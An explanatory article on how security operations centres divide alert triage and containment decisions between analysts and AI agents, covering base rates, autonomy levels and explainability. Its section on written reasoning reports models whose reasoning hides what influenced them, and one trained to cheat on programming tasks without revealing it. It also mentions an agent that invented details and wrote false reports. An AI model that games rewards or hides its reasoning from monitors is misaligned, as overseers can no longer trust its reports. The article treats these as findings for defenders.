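# Humans and AI in cybersecurity operations: shared decisions, responsibility and the risk of escalation

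## What does a security team do, and where did machines come in?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for intrusions and responds to them. Some organisations run their own, and others pay an outside company for the service. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), a yearly survey by the training organisation SANS Institute, found that the most common size for a fully staffed team was two to ten people and that 79% of teams worked around the clock.

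A security team's work starts with alerts, which are machine-generated notices of possible intrusions. Machines have therefore been involved from the start, but for a long time they mostly raised alerts and people worked out what the alerts meant. AI systems now also sort alerts, look up evidence, propose a conclusion and, in some organisations, act on it. People and AI systems that make security decisions together form a mixed team. A wrong decision by such a team can stop a hospital from treating patients, and it may be unclear who is responsible. If the team's response reaches into someone else's network, it can also start or worsen a dispute between organisations or states.

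### One alert from start to finish

In a 2026 SANS talk, John Hubbard said the work of every security operations center (SOC) comes down to the same few activities: collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating those that matter and responding to real threats. An invented case shows how these fit together.

At 2:50 on a Tuesday morning, somebody logs in to the server where a regional hospital keeps its X-rays and scans. The name and password belong to a radiographer who works day shifts, and the connection comes from an internet address in another country. The server records the login, and a central system that gathers logs from the whole network (a SIEM, for security information and event management) checks the record against its rules. One rule matches because this account has never before logged in between midnight and six. The system raises an alert, completing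 the step called detection without any human involvement.

An analyst on the night shift opens the alert and begins triage, which means deciding whether it is harmless, uncertain or a real intrusion. The radiographer may be on holiday and looking up a scan she forgot to label. A maintenance firm may have borrowed her account, against the rules but without bad intent, or a thief may have her password. The alert fits all three explanations equally well, so the analyst checks the staff rota, the leave calendar, whether the login passed a second check on the radiographer's phone, and what the account is doing now. These facts are spread across several systems, and some are known only to the ward manager.

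Suppose the radiographer does not answer her phone and the account has begun to copy patient files. The night analyst has no authority to take the imaging server off the network, so the alert goes to a more senior colleague. This is ticket escalation, and many SOCs organize their staff around it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a first tier of analysts who triage alerts, a second who investigate incidents, and a third who do forensic work and hunt for intruders.

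The senior analyst concludes that the intrusion is real. The team then moves to containment, which means acting inside the hospital's own network to stop the intrusion. Disabling the account takes seconds and, if the analyst is wrong, inconveniences one radiographer in the morning. Isolating the server would leave the emergency department without scans for the rest of the night. The same evidence may well justify disabling the account but not isolating the server. Once the danger is over, the team writes a report on what the intruder reached and how, and corrects the detection rule if necessary.

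Conflict escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of hostile action between organisations or states, and is unrelated to ticket escalation. The hospital's analysts would risk it if they broke into the foreign machine to delete the stolen files, since that machine may belong to another victim or to a government.

Real incidents follow a similar course, though less neatly. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, studies the records of the SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing site at the University of Illinois. In November 2021 an attacker who had tried several machines without success found a misconfigured database server at 3:42 a.m. and downloaded three files onto it two minutes later. The attacker then used the server to scan outside machines and guess passwords. Analysts cut off its traffic, opened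 a ticket, confirmed that the download was malicious and restored an image of the server for forensic work. The intrusion set off about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for one kind of repeated login attempt.

Analysts at that site detected 66% of successful attacks on the same day, but the investigations that followed, mostly done by hand, took 53 days on average.

### Why most alerts are false

The hospital's night analyst has good reason to doubt the alert before looking at any evidence, and the reason is arithmetic. Take 100,000 events, of which 10 are malicious, and a detector that catches 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless events, which is about 1,000. The analysts receive about 1,009 alerts, and 9 of them are real. Bayes' theorem gives the same result as a probability:

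P(malicious, given an alert) = (0.0001 × 0.90) / (0.0001 × 0.90 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.009

So fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, although most people would call the detector accurate. The base-rate fallacy is to assume that an accurate detector's alerts are reliable, overlooking how rare malicious events are. The table shows the effects of different improvements to the detector.

| Malicious events caught | Harmless events flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
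|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | about 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

Making false alarms very rare would change an analyst's day a great deal, while detecting every intrusion would hardly change it. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached this conclusion for a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If the detector missed nothing and flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of the alarms would be real. If it flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

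The Illinois records support this. Yang and colleagues counted more than 115 million network alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day for a SOC of nine people. They could tie only 0.01% of the alerts to successful attacks. Unusually, the site lets outside researchers connect to parts of its network from anywhere, so the numbers may not be the same at a bank or a hospital.

The records also show that "false" can be a misleading word for these alerts. At least 27% of the alerts came from real attacks that failed. Another 49% were benign triggers, alerts that correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation. The 21 practitioners in Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic's *99% False Positives* had also attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. The hospital's alert is a benign trigger too if the radiographer is on holiday. The rule correctly flagged the login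 as unusual, so refining its measure of "unusual" would not help. Knowing about the holiday would settle the matter.

A lack of alerts is also weak evidence that a network is safe. Of the 11 successful attacks in Illinois during the period of the alert data, 4 could not have been detected through the network alerts.

Surveys of companies give smaller numbers, but still more alerts than their staff can handle. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed 649 practitioners in North America in 2026. Their organisations received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them, CIO Dive reported. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) gives results from 250 respondents. Their median organisation received about 100 alerts a day, though a few very large ones pulled the mean close to 1,000. On average, the organisations left about 28% of alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of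 respondents said that an alert they had passed over later proved to matter.

Both surveys come from companies that sell AI tools to security teams (Crogl commissioned Ponemon's, and Kohgadai works for Prophet Security) and benefit when those teams appear overloaded. The surveys also cannot mean the same thing by "investigation". TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports that seven people handle the 4,330 alerts in the average organisation. If all seven work every day, each completes roughly 230 investigations a day, at about two minutes each. Kohgadai's respondents said a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average. Much of what Ponemon's respondents counted as investigation was presumably a brief look or automated work. The exact share of neglected alerts is therefore uncertain, but it is substantial in both surveys.

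Hiring alone will not close the gap. The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which a vendor also sponsored, calculates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts working without breaks. Security teams are also short of time. By Kohgadai's figures, an alert waits an average of 55 minutes before an analyst picks it up, while the security company CrowdStrike estimates that criminal intruders take an average of 29 minutes to spread beyond their first foothold.

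### From signature rules to AI agents

The idea of giving some of this work to machines is older than most of the tools now in use. Axelsson traces the field to a 1980 technical report in which James P. Anderson listed signs that an intruder was using somebody else's account. The first sign listed was use outside normal hours, which is the hospital's rule. Two approaches grew out of that work. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine. In what Axelsson calls policy detection, people decide in advance which behaviour is undesirable. SOCs still rely on one form of policy detection, signature rules, which match traces of known attacks. These rules often lack precision. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of how to design them, cites research in which unspecific rules caused analysts a lot of needless work.

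As early as 1988, researchers proposed combining the two approaches in a system that people could trust to respond to intrusions unsupervised, though they admitted that much research remained. Axelsson said the same in a footnote in 1999.

Automated response took a simpler form, the scripted playbook. Analysts already followed runbooks, written procedures for each type of alert. Orchestration platforms connect a team's separate tools so that software can carry out parts of these procedures. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2025) lists Splunk Phantom and IBM Resilient among the prominent examples. A script for the hospital's alert might look up the foreign address, check the leave calendar and disable the account if both looked suspicious. It would follow the same steps every time, even when the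 calendar was out of date. For narrow tasks this can be good enough. Since 2020 the Illinois SOC has let a router block the addresses behind certain alerts in real time, with no person involved.

Machine-learning detectors infer patterns from past data, so nobody has to write each pattern down. SOCs also use machine learning after detection to filter out probable false alarms, rank the remaining alerts and group those that seem to belong to one incident. *Ruling the Unruly* repeats the criticism that this is an "end of pipe" solution, which handles excess alerts instead of preventing them. There is also less evidence that it works in practice than the number of publications suggests. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies from 2015 to 2026 and found that only a small share tested a system in a working SOC, while most relied on public benchmark data or simulations.

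By 2019 some researchers wanted machines to work with people as teammates. In *Opportunities and Challenges for Human-Machine Teaming in Cybersecurity Operations*, the record of an expert panel at a human factors conference, Paul, Blaha and colleagues (2019) hoped that advances in cognitive science, AI and machine learning would make possible "a true intelligent teammate". A workshop for the US Department of Defense in July of that year described the machines then available as "essentially tools, not teammates", which needed a user's undivided attention and could not anticipate what a human partner intended. The organisers of C3E, a series of workshops on computational cybersecurity, raised three open questions that year that a more accurate detector would not answer: how people and machines could share their beliefs and intentions, how they could keep a common picture of the situation, and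 how to measure whether the team performed well.

SOC analysts can use chat assistants built on language models, which generate text in response to text, to summarise an incident, explain a suspicious command or draft a playbook. The analyst still decides what to ask and what to do with the answer. An AI agent needs less direction, because it chooses and carries out steps with software tools to reach a goal. Given the hospital's alert, an agent could query the rota, find out whether the login passed the second check, notice that files had been copied and write up a verdict with its evidence, without anyone having scripted that sequence. Albanese and colleagues propose treating such an agent as an apprentice, which would learn a SOC's unwritten knowledge from its analysts' corrections and have to convince them with evidence. This is a research plan, and they were still inviting SOCs to try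 it.

An agent that can reach a verdict can also act on it, so organisations have to decide how much it may do on its own. Under approval before action (often called "human in the loop"), the agent needs a person's consent before it acts. It can recommend disabling the radiographer's account, but the account stays open until the analyst agrees. Under supervision with veto ("human on the loop"), the agent acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. In this case, the agent disables the account at 2:51, and the analyst can restore it. Other arrangements fall between these two or outside them, and an organisation may choose one for the account and another for the server.

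In 2026 most teams were still cautious. Among the AI users in Kohgadai's survey, 44% let the AI recommend actions that a person then carried out, and 30% let it carry out low-risk actions by itself. None gave it full, unsupervised autonomy. According to the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. The SANS report, as Infosecurity Magazine quoted it, describes analysts who pick up AI tools individually, often with no agreed way of checking the results.

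## Which decisions go to the analyst and which to the machine?

When a hospital lets software disable a radiographer's account, it automates one step of a longer process. Other software may already have collected the login records and flagged the login time as unusual, and an analyst may still decide what to do about the imaging server. Most schemes for dividing the work therefore break a decision into steps before assigning any of them to the analyst or the machine.

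### Four stages of a decision

The best-known model for dividing work between people and machines comes from human factors, the study of how the two work together. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system may use a different level for each. In a hospital, for example, servers record logins automatically. A rule flags a login at an unusual hour, and the analyst checks it against the rota. If the analyst decides to disable the account, software does so on every system at once.

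In their model, Parasuraman and colleagues judged a level of automation first by its effect on the people who work with it, and second by the machine's reliability and the harm bad outcomes would cause. They argued that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. An analyst who approves fifty proposed shutdowns in a night has a different job from one who investigates ten alerts, and can make different mistakes.

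In *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues at the French institute SystemX, Airbus Protect and the grid operator RTE tried to work out which parts of a SOC's work a machine could take. They listed 29 functions and judged how much thought, attention and coordination each one needs. Extracting data, triggering detection rules and executing commands needed little of all three, but very few other functions were this easy. Planning a response and selecting a remedy needed slow thinking, close attention and several people. By these ratings, executing a command is among the easiest steps to automate, even though it can leave an emergency department without scans. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments and do not come from timing analysts at work.

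Some human factors researchers have criticized models of this kind. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators of complex systems actually do. In security work, for example, an analyst may disable an account partly to see whether the intruder tries another one, so the action is also a way of gathering information. The four stages are probably more useful for deciding what a machine may do than for predicting how a team will behave.

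### Automation, augmentation and collaboration

*A2C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme designed with SOCs in mind that sorts whole cases, instead of stages, into three ways of reaching a decision. Under automation, the AI system decides without human involvement. Under augmentation, it passes the case to a person and may add context or a recommendation. Under collaboration, the person and an AI system investigate together because neither can settle the case alone.

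Sorting the cases requires a machine that can recognise when it is out of its depth, and ordinary classifiers are bad at this. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. If it meets a kind of attack that was missing from its training data, it still has to choose one of the labels it has, and may do so with high confidence. Tariq and colleagues therefore put a separate component, the rejector, in front of the classifier. For each case x, the rejector calculates a score s(x) that measures how closely the case resembles the familiar ones, and compares it with a threshold θ:

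- if s(x) > θ, the case goes to the classifier, which decides;
- otherwise, the case goes to a human expert.

The rejector learns only from familiar cases, since no examples exist of attacks that have not yet appeared. If the expert cannot reach a conclusion either, she can investigate with another AI component, going back and forth with it over the logs and reports on known attackers until she is satisfied with the evidence.

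At the hospital, the classifier would handle a burst of password guesses from a known criminal address. The radiographer's login would probably go to the night analyst, along with the rota and a list of the copied files. If the login had passed the check on the radiographer's phone but she denied making it, the analyst might need the joint investigation.

Tariq and colleagues tested the scheme on KDDCup99, an old and much-used set of network records. Automation alone scored 33%. Passing unfamiliar cases to an expert raised the score only to 35%, while adding joint investigation raised it to as much as 96%. However, the researchers had withheld some classes of data from the AI, so it could not have labelled them correctly, and the experts were simulations whose knowledge the researchers had set. In a further test, language models played both the expert and its AI partner and detected up to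 85.7% of the unseen intrusions. The experiments show that the handovers can work if the expert and the AI have the knowledge the simulation assumes, but they do not measure how well a tired human analyst would perform.

Yaich and colleagues object that the three-mode scheme does not explain why or when a team should switch modes. The rejector partly answers this, but it tests only whether a case is familiar. A familiar-looking alert on the imaging server would stay with the machine, even though a mistake there would do far more harm than one on a receptionist's laptop. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, try to account for the stakes. They define five levels, from manual to fully autonomous, and match the level to the task's complexity, the importance of the system at risk and the trust the decision requires.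 They illustrate the framework with a ChatGPT-based assistant in a simulated SOC.

### What a system may do without asking

A machine can be capable without having much power. A program that investigates brilliantly but can only read logs has less power over a hospital than a ten-line script that can switch off a server. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) bases its scale on this distinction. The paper covers the related field of keeping online services running, where a wrong repair can also cause an outage. It rates each system by the most powerful action the system takes without a new human decision. The table applies the paper's five levels to the radiographer's login.

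| Level | What the system may do | On the hospital's alert | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Score or classify supplied data | Ranks the login as unusual | Interpret the score and act |
| L1, copilot | Retrieve, summarise and recommend | Summarises the login and suggests disabling the account | Choose the evidence and carry out every action |
| L2, read-only investigator | Choose and run its own queries | Checks the rota, the phone check and the copied files | Approve the conclusion and every change |
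| L3, supervised operator | Prepare or carry out a specific, approved action | Disables the account once the analyst agrees | Authorise each action |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and carry out reversible actions from a pre-approved list | Disables the account at 2:51 | Set the policy and review exceptions |

Approval before action corresponds to L3. Supervision with veto fits L4, as long as the action is reversible and on the list. Each step up requires more safeguards. At L3, a person must be able to preview the action and roll it back. At L4, Zhao and colleagues also ask for firm limits on what the system can touch, a trial on a small part of the network first, a check that the action worked and a kill switch. Even at the top of their scale, people set the system's limits.

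Zhao and colleagues then rated 22 systems built on language models by what each had done in its evaluation, rather than by what its designers hoped it would do. Fourteen were copilots and six were read-only investigators. Only two could change a running system, and both worked within tight restrictions. The evidence for one came from a user study, and for the other from interactive test environments. Neither had been tested in a controlled comparison in live use that measured both recoveries and harm.

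Security is likely to be a harder case than service operations, because human adversaries adapt to the tools people use against them (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Hephaestus*). A faulty payment service does not change its behaviour to get round a repair. A system that had qualified for L4 in service operations would therefore have to qualify again in a SOC.

### When should a machine contain an intrusion by itself?

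An organisation has to choose an authority level for each action an AI agent may take, and a simple calculation helps. Suppose an agent has examined an alert, estimates the probability of a real intrusion as p, and can either isolate the affected machine or leave it alone. Let C be the harm caused by isolating a machine that nobody has broken into. Let L be the harm that isolation prevents when the intrusion is real, minus the disruption it causes.

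Isolation brings an average benefit of p × L and an average cost of (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C, so the agent should act when

p > C / (C + L)

If isolating an office laptop by mistake costs 500 dollars in lost work, and stopping a real intruder there prevents a loss of 50,000 dollars, the threshold for isolating it is 500 / 50,500, or about a 1% chance that the intrusion is real. If wrongly shutting down the hospital's imaging server costs 2 million dollars in diverted ambulances and postponed operations, and rightly shutting it down saves 5 million, the threshold is 2 / 7, or about 29%.

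With the weakest detector in the base-rate example, 0.9% of alerts were real, just below the laptop's threshold. With a better one, 9 alerts in 109 were real, or about 8%. Isolating a laptop on each of those 109 alerts would mean about 100 mistakes, costing 50,000 dollars in all, and 9 successes worth 450,000. The policy would be worthwhile even though the machine would be wrong about 92% of the time. On servers like the hospital's, the same policy would cost 200 million dollars and save only 45 million.

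The calculation so far leaves out a third option, which is to ask an analyst. Suppose the analyst always reaches the right answer, but a real intruder does further damage W while she is looking. Asking then costs p × W on average, plus the value of her time. If her time costs little by comparison, the same algebra shows that acting at once is better than asking only when

p > C / (C + W)

If a half-hour delay on the imaging server costs 500,000 dollars, this threshold is 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Below that, the hospital should wake somebody up, unless p is so low that the alert is not worth her time. On the laptop, a delay might let the intruder spread and do 40,000 dollars of damage, so the threshold is 1.2%. The hospital could therefore choose supervision with veto for laptops and approval before action for the server.

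All of this depends on p, and a machine's stated confidence can be a poor estimate of it. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the alerts that a system scores at 40% turn out to be real. Suppose the hospital's agent reports 40% for alerts of which only 10% are real. The score clears the 29% threshold, so the agent shuts down the server, and each shutdown loses the hospital an average of 1.3 million dollars (0.9 × 2 million minus 0.1 × 5 million). Checking calibration takes many real intrusions, and most organisations have few; the research site in Illinois had 11 to learn from. An intruder who knows what makes the agent isolate a server can also fake those signs to raise its estimate of p, so that the hospital's own defences cause the outage.

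A second weakness is that whoever sets the threshold may not bear all the losses. For example, an outside security company that runs the hospital's containment might lose only 100,000 dollars in penalties for a wrongful shutdown, but be liable for the full loss from a missed intrusion. Based on its own losses, the company would set the threshold at about 2% instead of 29%. The hospital and its patients would bear the rest of the harm from wrongful shutdowns. The mismatch between who decides and who is harmed can be even greater when a defender acts outside its own network, where the damage may fall on someone who has no say in the decision.

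The formula also uses average costs, so it doesn't distinguish mistakes that people can correct from those they cannot. The analyst can restore a disabled account in the morning, but if the agent wipes the server, she may lose both the scans and the evidence of what happened. Two actions with the same average cost would have the same threshold, even if the team could reverse only one of them after learning more. Adding up costs alert by alert can also underestimate the total when many errors happen at once. A faulty rule that isolates a thousand laptops in the same minute may stop the whole organisation from working, which costs much more than a thousand times 500 dollars. Zhao and colleagues' conditions for L4, such as reversible actions and a small trial first, address these problems.

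### What current products may do unapproved

Scripted playbooks and other tools already carry out some containment without approval. According to Yaich and colleagues, many organisations use intrusion prevention systems that can isolate a compromised machine when it meets preset conditions. But Yaich and colleagues think people remain irreplaceable for judging how an attack affects the business or coordinating the response to a crisis.

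Microsoft offers tools with very different levels of authority. Guided Response, part of Security Copilot, sorts incidents, recommends actions and finds similar past incidents. Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI-assisted security has moved from prototype into everyday use. The analyst still takes the action, so the tool is a copilot on Zhao and colleagues' scale. Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender products, is close to L4. When it has high confidence that an attack is under way, it can disable a user account or cut a device off from others without waiting for approval, and the security team can undo the action afterwards. Microsoft has in effect divided the work as the threshold calculation would suggest, by automating quick and reversible actions.

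Smaller vendors describe similar limits. Sean Duca, who runs the autonomous SOC vendor getsoteria.ai, described "governed autonomy" on the podcast KBKast (2026), in which the machine acts alone but only within a boundary it cannot set or cross. His company uses shadow mode, a common way to test a system by comparing its decisions with people's before it may act. The company requires 85% agreement, and the system hands everything back to a person when it fails. However, an agreement rate alone is a weak test. If fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, a machine that dismissed every alert would agree with careful analysts more than 99% of the time. A buyer would want to know the agreement rates for real intrusions and for proposed shutdowns.

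The AI company Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview too capable at attacking computer systems for general release, and has given access only to vetted partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. Li and colleagues cite reports that the model has found large numbers of flaws in widely used software. Finding a flaw before an intruder does is valuable defensive work, but it takes place before there is an alert to handle. A partner that wanted to use such a model in its SOC would still have to decide whether the model could disable an account without human approval.

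Buyers seem less ready than vendors to let AI act without approval. Darktrace's *How to Evaluate AI Vendors* reports the company's own survey of security professionals, who thought they could see well enough how their AI tools reasoned but did not trust the tools to take remedial action on their own. Darktrace sells AI security products, so this finding runs against its interest in appearing to have willing customers. AI users in the Prophet Security survey were similarly cautious.

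### Should the machine run the defence alone?

Curt Aubley, chief executive of a security vendor, Sevii, that stands to gain if customers agree, thinks this caution has gone too far. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) argues that it is time to take AI "off the leash" because autonomous systems let defenders find and remove threats at machine speed.

The evidence on timing partly supports him. If intruders spread faster than analysts pick up alerts, as the vendors' figures suggest, then waiting for an analyst's approval often means acting after the damage is done. Human decisions are also not always careful. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts who face a steady stream of poor alerts start to suppress whole categories, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. Skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. A fair comparison would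 therefore be between the machine and an analyst working under these conditions, rather than one who has time to investigate every alert thoroughly.

Steve Durbin of the Information Security Forum takes the opposite view. The Forum is a membership organisation that advises companies on managing security risk, so he too has a professional interest in the answer, though not in selling autonomous tools. In *Why We Can't Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, Durbin (2026) says he is "extremely skeptical" of sales pitches in which a company installs a system and leaves it to clean up. His main reasons, extracted in Briefly under the same title, are that few organisations can guarantee their data is sound from start to finish, that organisations lose track of where their data came from, and that models become less accurate over time. He concludes that removing human oversight from such a system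 does not improve it.

Aubley worries mainly about W, the damage that an intruder does while the machine waits for a person. Durbin worries mainly about p, because bad data and ageing models make the machine's estimate of it unreliable. Both can be right about the same hospital. On a laptop, W is large and a mistake costs little, so even a rough estimate of p is good enough. On the imaging server, a mistake costs millions, so a hospital that cannot vouch for its data should not let an agent shut the server down on its own. Research supports Durbin's position when mistakes are this costly, since few of the studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed tried a system in a working SOC.

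Better estimates would weaken Durbin's objection but would not settle who should be in charge. Duca treats confidence and permission as separate requirements, and a machine must meet both before it acts. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction for service operations, where further evidence can make an agent more certain but cannot expand what it is allowed to do. An agent might be 99% sure that the radiographer's stolen files are on a particular machine abroad, but it would still need permission to access that machine and delete them, which the hospital may have no right to give.

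## Why is it hard for each side to follow the other's reasoning?

Before an analyst agrees to shut down a hospital's imaging server, she needs to know why the agent proposes it. If she cannot follow its reasoning, she can either repeat the investigation, which wastes most of the agent's work, or approve the shutdown on faith. The agent has a similar problem when she closes an alert as harmless, because she may write a single word on the ticket without recording her reason.

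The analyst needs a way to verify the machine's claim without redoing the work. How far this is possible depends partly on why the machine's reasons are hidden.

### Scores, learned policies and trade secrets

A machine-learning detector might give the radiographer's night login a score of 93% without any explanation. It calculates the score from many measurements at once, and no step in the calculation corresponds to a reason a person would give. Ndichu and colleagues warn that such opaque scores lead analysts to trust the tool too much or to dismiss it.

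Some experimental defence agents learn by trial and error in a simulated network, a method called reinforcement learning. The agent observes the state of the network, s, takes an action, a, and receives rewards, for example by losing points for each infected machine. In one common form of the method, it learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each action:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

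Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. It may cut off a printer on the radiology ward because, in thousands of simulated attacks, cutting off machines in that position led to fewer infections several steps later. That lesson is spread across the neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than written down as a rule.

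In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the US Army Cyber Institute consider this kind of opacity especially serious in network defence, because a wrong action can disrupt friendly systems or open a gap for the intruder. They describe several possible remedies, including calculating which observations influenced an action and having a language model explain it. Nobody has yet validated any of them in operational defence. A language model's account of why another system cut off a printer could also be only a plausible guess, which would leave the analyst with two opaque systems.

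Sometimes the reasons exist in readable form, but the vendor keeps them from the customer. A security company may hide its detection rules so that competitors cannot copy them and intruders cannot learn to avoid them. Companies that sell language models also withhold reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. A hospital can try to make access to the evidence behind each alert a condition of purchase, but no contract can produce a readable reason for the detector's 93%.

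### Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to make them easier to follow. An agent might write that the radiographer's login came from an address used by a maintenance firm, that the firm had a visit scheduled, and that the alert is therefore harmless. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it describes what led to the answer. Reasoning can be sensible, and even correct, without being faithful.

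In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so faithful reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, and the percentages may differ for newer ones, but a SOC can still use the method. If an agent's verdict changes when somebody deletes an earlier analyst's comment from the ticket, and the agent's reasoning never mentioned the comment, then the reasoning left out something that affected the verdict.

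Training can also make reasoning less informative. In another 2025 study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning showed that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to cheat without writing about it. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. A SOC that relies on reading an agent's reasoning therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will be easier to supervise, and should repeat its checks whenever it changes models.

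How much this matters depends on what the analyst uses the reasoning for. To decide about the radiographer's account, she can check each claim in the reasoning. She can confirm the maintenance visit with one phone call, for example. If the claims are true and support the verdict, it makes little difference whether the model reached it that way. But if she also wants to predict what the agent will do with the next alert, she needs to know what really influenced it, and unfaithful reasoning will mislead her even when every claim in it is true.

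### What analysts know but never write down

Analysts can be just as hard to follow. Albanese and colleagues, at George Mason University and the University of South Florida, build on more than a decade of fieldwork in which researchers took jobs as analysts in company and university SOCs and observed their colleagues as anthropologists would. They found that analysts rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which people use without having put it into words. An analyst may know which servers the business cannot do without, which department always forgets to announce its tests, and which odd traffic pattern has never been a threat. The researchers had to do the job themselves and earn their colleagues' trust before they could record much of this knowledge.

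An agent that learns from old tickets misses what analysts knew but didn't record, and may draw the wrong lesson. Suppose the night analyst learns from the ward manager that the radiographer is on holiday abroad, and closes the alert as "benign" without recording the conversation. The ticket now links a night login from a foreign country to a harmless outcome, but leaves out the analyst's reason. An agent that trains on many such tickets could learn to ignore foreign logins at night.

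The apprentice agent that Albanese and colleagues propose would learn on the job instead. The analyst asks it to do part of an investigation, such as searching the logs for signs of misuse, and it returns an answer with its reasons. She corrects the agent in ordinary language or edits its answer, and the system keeps a transcript. A researcher in the SOC notes what the transcript leaves out, such as an assumption that everyone in the room shares, and removes factual errors from the exchanges before the agent learns from them. The team can then use the material to improve the agent's instructions, retrain it on corrected examples, or give it a store of local knowledge to consult. Albanese and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might also pick up and amplify the analysts' biases.

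So far they have tested only an early part of this plan. Researchers who had worked as first-tier analysts in a university SOC built an agent on an open language model with about 20 billion parameters and connected it to the SOC's log search and a public database of malicious files and addresses. They processed ten real tickets both with the agent and by hand. The agent found relevant threat information for 80% of the tickets. For the others, it produced irrelevant associations or invented details such as internet addresses, then looked up the invented details and wrote incorrect reports. The researchers could see this because the system logged every query the agent sent. Such a log is often more useful to an analyst than the agent's explanation because it records what the agent did.

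The prototype cannot yet learn from corrections, so the trial does not show that an agent can acquire an analyst's unwritten knowledge. The agent treated some alerts as low priority because they resembled harmless network scans, and Albanese and colleagues see early signs of such learning in this. But a language model could have learned about harmless scans from public texts. A better test would use something only the local analysts know, such as which department forgets to announce its tests.

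### Do explanations help analysts?

The most common way to explain a detector's score is feature attribution, which divides the score among the facts that went into it. One widely used method, SHAP, is based on a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. Suppose a detector gives an average login a score of 2%. The unusual hour alone would raise the score to 10%, the foreign address alone would raise it to 12%, and the two together raise it to 40%. The hour adds 8 points if the calculation considers it first and 28 if it considers it second, so SHAP gives it the average, 18. The address adds 10 or 30 points and gets 20. The parts add up to the score:

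2 + 18 + 20 = 40

The analyst now knows which facts influenced the detector, but she has learned nothing new about the login. The hour would have added the same 18 points if the radiographer were on holiday. A counterfactual explanation shows what would have changed the result. In this case, the same login during the day would have scored 12%. Ndichu and colleagues think counterfactuals suit SOCs particularly well because they suggest what to investigate next.

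*PROVEX* (2025) describes a system that uses attribution to explain alerts from a detector that records which programs start other programs, open files or connect to outside machines. In one simulated attack, the detector alone produced a dense diagram of events. PROVEX picked out the web server starting a command shell, which had never happened before, and then the shell reading a sensitive file and contacting an outside address. An analyst can look up each event, so the explanation is fairly easy to verify. However, the developers and their peers judged the system's usefulness themselves and did not measure whether analysts made better decisions with it.

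*SoK* (2022), a review of explanation methods for security, points out that a single wrong log entry in an explanation can lead an analyst to misjudge an alert, whereas people can understand an explanation of an image even if it highlights a few irrelevant pixels. It adds that inaccurate explanation methods can still score well on the usual quality measures.

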